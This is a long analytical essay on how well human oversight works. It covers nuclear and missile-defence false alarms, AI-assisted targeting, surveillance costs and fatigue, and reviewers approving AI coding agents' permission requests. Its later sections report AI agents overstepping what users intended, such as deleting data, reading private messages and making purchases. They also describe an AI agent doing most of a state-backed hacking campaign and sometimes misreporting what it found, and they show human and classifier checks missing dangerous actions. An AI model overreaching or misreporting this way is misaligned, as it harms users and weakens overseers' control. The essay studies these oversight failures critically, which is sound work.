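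According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its classification rules covered such missiles from all over the world, although they could have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked its normal voice and data links to headquarters, so its crew could not ask anyone who might have known about a returning British jet.

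The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. It also thought that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a real missile aimed at their radar, waiting a few more seconds could have got them killed.

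The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per engagement. At that ratio, even a very low rate of false identification will present some friendly aircraft to crews as targets, and crews trained to trust the system have little reason to question its identifications. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

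NORAD's officers in 1979 and 1980 had a second source of data and regular practice with false alarms, whereas the Patriot crew had one screen and training that discouraged delay. Human review gave the Tornado very little protection because the crew had almost no information beyond what was already in the computer.

### When there is no time to ask

Scharre measures a weapon's risk by the damage it could do before a human regains control. By that measure, weapons that must wait for permission before each shot are less risky. The Patriot crews could at least stop after one mistake.

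Supporters of automatic systems reply that some attacks leave no time to ask for permission. A radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in roughly 90 seconds, and at 800 metres a second in 35. The ship's defences have to detect, identify and hit it in that time, possibly while several others are approaching. If a person had to approve each shot, the ship could be lost.

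Scharre accepts this, noting that at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can engage targets on their own under human supervision. His measure is still useful for deciding how to use them. A crew can switch on automatic fire only during an attack, limit it to small fast objects, or load only a few rounds at a time. Each option reduces the damage from an error without requiring anyone to judge a missile in 35 seconds, but also reduces protection against a large attack.

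Nuclear retaliation is different, because a country whose forces can survive an attack does not have to respond while the missiles are in the air. After the June alarms, Odom proposed in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* command systems that could survive a large attack and let the president respond "at a time of our choosing", instead of in the five or ten minutes NORAD could provide. That would loosen the coupling between warning and launch. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought US policy had been moving the other way. He argued that once war plans included launching while under attack, the safeguard of waiting for confirmation grew weaker.

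### AI-assisted targeting

Software that proposes targets creates time pressure that does not come from the enemy's weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man. According to the report, the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

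In an official statement, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The claims rest on anonymous testimony.

If the officers' figures were right, reviewing all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 would be wrong. Checking that each target is a man would catch very few of these errors, because that check has almost nothing to do with whether he is a militant. A much longer review would not help either if the reviewer saw only the system's own reasons.

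*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a later Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, says that the steps from finding a target to striking it can shrink from hours to minutes or even seconds, but it gives no measured review times. It also discusses researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nominally in charge takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

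In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the US Congress added to its annual defence law a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of communications from command authorities.

The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The useful doubts of 1979, 1980 and 1983 came from officers who judged warnings, several levels below anyone who could make that decision. A country could automate all the judging of warnings, give its president a false warning rated as highly certain and five minutes to respond, and still keep its promise. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system also kept people in control in this narrow sense. If contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could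 launch rockets that transmitted launch orders to the missile silos. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 was broader, because it required a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

### What near misses cannot show

Every nuclear false alarm that historians have been able to study ended without a launch. This doesn't show that human doubt nearly always works, because a failure might have left nobody to study it. The record would look much the same if doubt were less reliable and people had been lucky.

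A simple model shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose doubt stops a serious false alarm with probability q, there have been n such alarms, and historians would still be around to study a failure with probability s. The chance that historians, if there are any, find n successes and no failures is

qⁿ / (qⁿ + s × (1 − qⁿ))

GAO counted five threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. For n = 5, the table shows how strongly a record with no failures favours a 90% success rate for doubt over a 50% rate.

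| Chance that historians survive a failure | Strength of the evidence for 90% over 50% |
|---|---|
| Certain | 19 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 to 1 |
| None | 1 to 1 (no evidence) |

In the model, every alarm is equally dangerous and only doubt prevents a launch. A real launch required several further decisions, so a duty officer's mistake would often not have led to one. The record is therefore better evidence about the whole chain of command than about any one officer's doubt.

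Secrecy keeps other cases out of the public record. The public did not learn of a six-second false warning on 28 May 1980 until 2012, and Petrov's superiors never honoured him for what he did. Governments may hold secret records of false alarms in which an officer was slower to doubt the warning, or passed it up the chain of command and someone else stopped it.

Counting only nuclear near misses makes human judgement look better than it is, but the air defence record has the opposite bias. Investigators examined the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries because people had died, whereas a crew that hesitates and correctly holds fire usually leaves no report. Counting only the investigated cases therefore makes human judgement look worse than it is. Estimating how often doubt works would require a record of every false identification, including those that crews rejected. Military exercises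 can supply part of this record because the organisers know which targets are false, but the crews know that nobody is shooting at them.

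## Does human fatigue limit the harm people can do?

Doubt stops an action only if someone sees a reason to stop. Fatigue can stop one when nobody has noticed anything wrong, because the people doing the work have to rest. A harmful campaign that takes a lot of human work therefore needs many people, who cost money and go home at night. This puts a ceiling on its size. (Reviewers who check other people's work also get tired, but that mainly affects how many errors they miss.)

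The ceiling on the number of actions per week is

A = n × w / a

where n is the number of people, w the hours each can work in a week, and a the hours of human work each action takes. Fatigue keeps w low. Automation mostly reduces a, and if a falls to almost nothing, a few people can carry out a huge number of actions.

Human fatigue plausibly limits the harm people can do, but there is little direct evidence that fatigue itself protects anyone. The best figures measure the cost of human labour, and fatigue is only one reason for that cost.

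### The price of following someone

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered police use of a GPS tracker to record the movements of a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that an eighteenth-century constable would have needed "incredible fortitude and patience" to do the same by hiding in a coach. He argued that before computers, the strongest protections of privacy were practical, because watching someone for weeks took so many agents and vehicles that police did it only in unusually important cases.

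Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the costs in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. Secretly following a car through a city takes five cars with an agent in each, so that one can follow whichever way the suspect turns. Running the cars adds $25 an hour, bringing the total to $275 an hour. Two agents can fit a GPS tracker in an hour and remove it in another, and the monthly service fee is about $40.

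| Method | One day | 28 days | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $6,600 | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $2,720 | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location data (cheapest company) | $30 | $30 | $0.04 |

Following a car with five others for 28 days cost 770 times as much as using a GPS tracker. Police pay the same for 28 days of GPS tracking as for one, because nobody has to stay awake to follow the car. The beeper, an older device that agents had to follow from a few miles away, saved much less because two agents still had to be on duty the whole time.

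These figures also give a rough idea of how much fatigue lowered the ceiling. Keeping five agents on duty around the clock for 28 days takes 3,360 hours of work. FBI agents average a 50-hour week, so following one person takes about 17 agents, and an office of 100 could follow only six people at a time. If agents never needed rest, five could do the job of 17. Fatigue therefore lowered the ceiling by a factor of at most about 3.4, and probably less, since people also limit their working hours for other reasons. The tracker cut the work from 3,360 hours to four, mostly by removing the need for a person to follow the car.

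Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of equipment and of analysing the data. If an agent spent an hour a day reviewing each suspect's movements, the tracker would cost $1,640 for 28 days, and the five cars would cost about 113 times as much as the tracker instead of 770 times. Software can reduce the work of reviewing too. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a law article about AI that analyses police camera footage, argues that the Supreme Court's concern about long-term tracking should extend to this kind of surveillance.

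The high cost forced police to choose the cases they cared about most. This protected people of little interest to them, but also some dangerous suspects whom they had no staff to follow. Police could still exceed the usual limit if they were willing to pay. After the *Jones* decision, the FBI in many cases replaced GPS trackers with teams of six to eight agents, according to a news report that Bankston and Soltani cite.

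They also cite a survey in which 83% of more than 70 police agencies used GPS to track suspects. It seems very likely that the police followed more people once tracking became cheap, but neither source shows how many more, and a price comparison can't measure the increase.

Bankston and Soltani propose replacing the lost protection with a legal one, much as Surden recommended for hidden constraints in general. They argue that if a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, courts should treat its use as a search under the US Constitution. GPS tracking would easily meet this test, but the beeper would not. They admit that drawing the line at ten is somewhat arbitrary.

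### An espionage campaign run mostly by an AI agent

Police trackers replaced people doing simple, repetitive work, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes software doing skilled work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected the campaign in September 2025. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases.

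Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the work, and that people had to step in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second. In one example from Anthropic's full report, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving work that had taken the agent one to four hours.

If the people running the campaign did only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations as it could by hand, assuming that working hours had been its limit. But the agent sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

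All of this comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent and recommends using AI for defence in the same report. The company could see how the group used Claude but not what else the group was doing, so it may have missed some of the human work. It does not explain in detail how it arrived at 80–90%. The report names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that others could check. Outside security researchers criticised this omission and questioned how autonomous the attack had been.

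Anthropic also greatly overstated the agent's pace at first, reporting thousands of requests per second in its summary. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second, which is still faster than any person could work.

Even if every estimate is right, the account doesn't show that the agent caused more harm than human hackers would have. People chose the targets, and nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations a human team would have broken into with the same budget. The agent's persistence also worked against the attackers, since Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Defenders get tired too, and automation increased how much they could do as well. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data from the attack.

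### Soldiers and machines

People who debate autonomous weapons disagree about whether to keep human limits in war. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the UN, Heyns (2013) asked countries to suspend work on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. He argued that law is only one restraint on war. People also fear dying and losing those they love, and most are reluctant to kill. A government that can send machines has less fear and reluctance to overcome, and its public may stop paying attention to the war.

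Heyns mentions fatigue only briefly. He warns that "tireless war machines" could lead to permanent low-level conflict that leaves no chance to rebuild. He offers no evidence that exhaustion has ended wars, and the restraints he discusses at length are fear, grief and reluctance.

He accepts that machines would not kill out of revenge or panic, and that each conflict might therefore cause fewer deaths. But he is concerned about total deaths, which would still rise if machines halved the deaths in an average conflict and the number of conflicts more than doubled.

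Critics of this reasoning say it would also count against precision bombs, or anything else that makes war less dangerous for the side using it. Heyns answers that reducing the risk to soldiers differs from removing it completely for one side, which he thinks is closer to one-sided killing than to war.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Arkin sees human nature as the main problem. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high anger, a lot of combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

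A machine need not feel anger or fear. It doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target. Arkin adds that it could avoid the mistake of the *Vincennes* crew, who interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected.

Arkin counts endurance as a military advantage, but freedom from fatigue isn't on his list of ethical advantages. *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, which makes the same case, also blames carelessness for civilian deaths, and tiredness is an obvious cause of carelessness. Arkin cites a study of the Second World War which found that 98% of surviving troops had some kind of psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous combat. An army has to withdraw soldiers in that condition, which limits how long it can keep fighting with the same people. Until it withdraws them, they are armed and in no state to make careful decisions.

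In terms of the harm formula from the first section, Heyns worries mostly about r, the number of times someone uses force, while Arkin wants to reduce p, the share of those uses that are wrongful. Both could be right, because a machine might commit fewer abuses per mission and still do more harm if its owners send it on many more missions.

Arkin and Heyns are closer on policy than in their arguments. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin supports the moratorium that Heyns called for, though he considers an outright ban premature. He thinks machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do in narrow, well-defined situations, but "not soon and not easily".

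### What tiredness does to judgement

Research on sleep gives Arkin some support. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review of earlier studies, describes an experiment in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five to six hours a night, but it found few studies of ethical decisions. More studies have examined risk, and *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked lost sleep to riskier decisions. The same paper describes a survey of 679 US soldiers in Afghanistan in which those who slept too little had more accidents and made more mistakes.

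Tired people may also be slower to see that a decision has a moral side. *Battlefield ethics training* cites two studies that linked lost sleep to a weaker ability to recognise moral issues. It also cites another study in which people took longer over moral decisions but did not make worse ones.

*Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* used a test that scores how much people rely on general principles when reasoning about a dilemma. Scores were slightly lower on night shifts than during the day. The drop was much larger in an earlier study of military cadets who slept two and a half hours a night for five days. The cadets who had scored highest when rested lost the most. But these tests measure how people reason in a written test, and someone with a lower score won't necessarily treat others worse.

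The evidence from workplaces is mixed. *Sleep and Organizational Behavior* reports that tired workers are more willing to justify aggression and to avoid rules they consider unfair. *A Matter of Health?*, a study of workplace bullying, cites research in which supervisors who had slept badly were more abusive the next day. But it also reports that short sleep did not significantly explain aggression or abusive supervision, so sleep quality may matter more than duration.

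Lost sleep and bad conduct can also have a common cause. Soldiers who sleep least may be the ones in the heaviest fighting, and they may be angry because friends have died. The link between anger and mistreatment in Arkin's survey is also a correlation, which does not prove that the anger came first. Researchers can avoid this problem in experiments by choosing who loses sleep, but cheating in an experiment is very different from hitting a prisoner.

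If fatigue does reduce moral awareness, it also weakens dissent, because a tired clerk is less likely to notice that a debt letter is unjust.

### When fatigue reduces harm

Whether fatigue reduces harm overall depends on what the work is for. The table uses invented numbers to compare two groups whose output falls by 30% when they are tired. One is a benefits office, where tiredness also doubles the error rate. The other is a gang that sends fake debt letters, all of them harmful.

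| | Letters sent | Harmful letters | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office, rested | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Benefits office, tired | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Fraud gang, rested | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Fraud gang, tired | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Fatigue prevents 30 of the gang's letters. In the office, it leads to two more harmful letters and 32 fewer correct ones. Fatigue would reduce the number of harmful letters from the office only if the office's error rate stayed below about 7.1%.

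Fatigue is most useful as a safeguard when the whole activity is harmful, as with fraud or the persecution of a minority. Even then, it can do extra damage by impairing judgement, for example if exhausted soldiers stop distinguishing fighters from bystanders. In ordinary work, where most actions are useful, fatigue leaves people waiting for refunds or medical treatment.

None of the research described here documents a harmful campaign that shrank because the people running it were tired. Robodebt comes close to a test of what happens when fatigue no longer limits volume, but other things changed too. A cleaner test would compare the same activity under the same rules before and after software took over the tiring part.

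An organisation can keep the volume of work down without worsening judgement by sending people home before they are exhausted. The 50-hour week limited an office of 100 agents to six suspects whether or not any of the agents were tired.

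## Do human reviewers catch the harmful actions they are asked to approve?

Fatigue makes reviewers let more harmful actions through, although it also reduces the number of targets a hacker attacks. AI coding agents often ask for the user's permission before running a command that could do damage, so their safety depends partly on how well people answer these requests.

Two tests from August 2026 gave very different results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 13.6% of 1,053 people blocked a clearly dangerous command. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people blocked about 60% of the actions an AI agent tried to take beyond its instructions. Older research on attention and automation helps explain why reviewers miss such actions, and why they miss far more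 in some settings than in others.

### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his test, which Noyes describes in a history of this research, people watched a clock-like device that normally moved in single steps, and they had to report an occasional double step.

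When people watched for signals over a two-hour session, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. People also miss more signals when signals are rare, and those who had practised with rare signals kept doing worse even after signals became common. Shorter shifts, breaks and feedback all helped in Mackworth's experiments.

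Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to real work. A report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, noted that the evidence came almost entirely from simple tasks. It cited an early critic who said realistic simulations of radar and sonar search had never shown this form of decline. The National Academies describe experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed some signals throughout.

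Approving requests also differs from watching a screen. The agent stops and waits, so the user can't overlook a request the way an airman could overlook a blip, but the user can still answer it without reading it.

### A reviewer who never gets tired

In many vigilance studies, people became less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were, though they could still tell signals from background as well as before. The National Academies explain these results with signal detection theory, which measures ability and willingness separately. A reviewer's sensitivity is her ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and her criterion is how suspicious she must be before she blocks a request.

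A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes low should block a request when

(chance it is harmful ÷ chance it is harmless) × cost of approving a harmful request > cost of blocking a harmless one

The table shows the effects of this rule, using invented figures. Approving a harmful request is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Harmful requests usually look more suspicious, but the two groups overlap (the sensitivity, d′, is 2). The reviewer is equally alert in every row.

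| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.05% |

When only one request in 10,000 is harmful, this reviewer lets nine out of ten harmful requests through, even though she is alert and careful. If she blocked more of them, she would also block so many harmless requests that the total loss from her errors would rise.

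A reviewer would be stricter if approving a harmful request did more damage, and approving a command that deletes a company's live database could do far more than 100 times as much damage as a needless refusal. But she will tend to act on the consequences she expects to face herself. An employee with a deadline feels every interruption and may never see the damage from a bad approval.

A reviewer's catch rate is hard to interpret without the share of harmless requests the same person blocks, because someone who refuses every request catches every harmful one but also stops all the useful work.

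### Following the machine's advice

Reviewers can also miss errors because they rely on the system they are checking. In a 1992 flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist recommended that pilots with an engine fire shut down the wrong engine. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots followed it, compared with 25% who shut down the wrong engine when using a traditional checklist.

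*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), which describes this study, distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without looking at readily available evidence, as when a pilot never looks at the other instruments. In the strong form, they know about the contrary evidence but follow the system anyway because they give its advice more authority, as when a pilot looks at the other instruments and still trusts the checklist.

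Their definition excludes errors by people who had no reasonable chance to check. They put the reported 20-second reviews of targets from Israel's Lavender system in this category, to the extent that the analysts lacked time to verify anything. In those cases, they attribute the fault to how the army used the system rather than to the analysts' trust in it.

Experience does not reliably protect people from trusting software too much. In a mammogram study cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong advice from software made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience. Less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow it, but in another study experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem the system had not flagged. People can also trust software too little. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, some people reject its advice even when it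 performs better than they do.

### Why the checker's job is so hard

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to leave people with a job they are badly placed to do. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator watched in case something went wrong.

Her paper claims that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's results don't support a claim that strong, since accuracy dropped by only 10%. But she raises a harder problem. A company installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person, using more information, so the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, as each of the child orders at Knight Capital would have.

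Bainbridge also discusses the common practice of making operators log readings to keep them alert. She points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" takes even less attention than copying a number.

Operators also need to know what has been happening. In plants run by hand, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to respond to an automated system has had no such preparation. A programmer who is doing something else when a coding agent asks for permission is similarly unprepared.

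Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has only watched for years may be unable to take over when the automation fails. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Her short paper argues from other people's studies, and she did not measure these effects herself.

### Anthropic's test

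Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before many of its actions. In August 2026 the company announced that "auto mode" would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, decides instead. It checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

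To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They answered permission requests while doing coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured.

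Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands. Its figures give this breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%, so the testers let through almost eight times as many. Having the testers check as well would have added only six blocked commands, raising the total to 89.6%. (How much a second checker adds in general depends heavily on this kind of overlap.)

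The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the testers' failure to block commands. If they had blocked commands at the early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and more than four-fifths would still have got through.

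The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who saw it after 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also does not report how often testers blocked harmless requests, so readers cannot tell whether testers became worse at recognising danger or just less willing to refuse anything.

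### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support a change to the product. The company reports that customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more units of finished code, so it has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The figures may still be right, but an outside group should repeat the test before anyone treats 13.6% as typical of human reviewers.

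The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and independent evidence shows that this affects how people respond. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, like the one Anthropic's testers were working in. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than they would be at home.

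The test may also have removed a real user's main advantage, which is knowing what she wanted. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee intended. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may not have agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user would know whether she meant that, but a paid tester with no project of her own would have to guess, much as the classifier does.

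Some of the 52 cases were in the collection because an employee had refused the action, so people doing their own work catch some dangerous actions. The collection can't show what share they catch, because it leaves out the actions that nobody noticed.

### What users do in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but the figure is weak evidence for that. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, so users would be refusing more than safety alone requires.

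The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the work plans Claude presents for approval. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and users see them before the agent has started. Users also have many reasons unrelated to safety for rejecting a plan, such as preferring a different design. The 39% rejection rate therefore shows that users don't approve everything an agent proposes, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

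The settings people choose are stronger evidence that they find the requests a burden. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a request, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions and people caught 13.6% of those they saw, they would stop only about 10% of all dangerous commands, because requests would appear in only three-quarters of sessions.

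In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of users said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Many also said they saved their attention for risky requests. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 56% said they would never grant full control of the machine. A sensible reviewer might work this way, approving most requests quickly and stopping at the few that could do serious damage. But if everyone did what they describe, Anthropic's testers should have blocked far more than 17% of clearly dangerous commands, even early in a session. Either the testers were less careful because nothing was at stake, or people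 overestimate how reliably they notice risky requests, and we can't tell which from these two studies.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions manually with sessions run in auto mode. The sessions were ones its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

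Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, these percentages do not measure how often harm occurs in each mode. Suppose 63 manual sessions and 63 auto mode sessions contained serious harm. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also look alarming, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the amount of harm was the same.

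Users also choose which mode to work in. Anthropic advises them to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems, so anyone who follows this advice will do their most dangerous work in manual mode. The difference could still be real, and it fits the experiment, but the comparison can't show that auto mode caused it.

### An independent experiment

In Yan's experiment, people without a professional background in software supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases during one scripted day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond those tasks. The overreach included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

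The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

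| | Step-by-step approval | AI review first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Rules set in advance blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, participants who set them blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every step (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The rules also blocked less than the AI review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

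The rules failed mainly because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Every private-information action in the simulation was overreach, so choosing "never" for that rule would have blocked them all without hindering any task, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants did not know this when they set the rule, and asking each time may have seemed the cautious choice.

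It isn't clear why people who had set rules approved more when asked. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. Or the strictest people may have chosen "never" and so received no requests, leaving more permissive people to answer. But that can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreaching actions in this group went ahead, even when the total includes those the rules blocked automatically.

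The AI reviewer correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A good classifier therefore offers limited protection if it refers suspect actions to people who then approve them. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue after an action is blocked and turns to the user only in some cases.

This result also counts against the rarity of bad requests as the full explanation. Overreach made up 7 of the 10 requests in the AI review group and 7 of 18 in the step-by-step group. If people became stricter when bad requests were common, the AI review group should have blocked more, but it did slightly worse. Ten requests may have been too few for people to notice how many were bad, particularly since nobody told them when they had made a mistake.

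Yan registered the main comparisons in advance and had no funding from an employer or institution. Yan later recruited extra people for the rules-only group, so not all participants were randomly assigned. The result was similar in the original sample, although only 16 people in it had set rules. As in Anthropic's study, nothing real was at stake.

### Why the two studies differ

People approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions in Yan's step-by-step group and 86.4% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Long sessions explain only part of the gap between the studies. Yan's participants answered 18 requests, but Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

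The wording of the requests probably matters more. Yan described each action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money. Anyone can understand "read private messages", but many dangerous computer commands look much like ordinary ones, and a tester who did not recognise the danger had no reason to refuse. Approving a command for that reason would show a lack of knowledge rather than automation bias. Anthropic's test doesn't show whether testers failed to recognise the danger, failed to read the request or decided to trust the agent.

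Yan's participants also knew what the assistant was supposed to do that day, so they could compare each request with the assignment. More than a third of the requests they reviewed were overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command, sometimes after dozens of ordinary requests.

The studies also counted different things as failures. In Yan's step-by-step group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it. The call accounts for almost a third of the group's approvals of overreach, and without it the approval rate falls from 40.3% to 32%. Approving it, if that was a mistake at all, was a much smaller one than approving a command that destroys data.

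Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Researchers could test the effect of wording directly by showing half of Anthropic's testers a plain description of what the command would do.

### Rubber stamps in other work

The same failure occurs when people review automated decisions about other people. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls it "quasi-automation" when a system makes the decisions itself and includes a person mainly to rubber-stamp them.

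Wagner gives the example of airport police, who receive lists of passengers that software has flagged as suspicious. In theory the officers may ignore the software, but police forces use the searches to check whether it flags the right people, so an officer who skips a search also undermines that check. Wagner cites the European border agency's figure that a guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and thinks officers are unlikely to get much longer to judge a computer's suggestion.

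This example shows how little time officers have, but it gives no measured error rate. The 12 seconds refer to ordinary border checks, and Wagner's claim that officers nearly always follow the software rests partly on private conversations. Wagner cites better figures from research on self-driving cars, in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control from the automation and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control.

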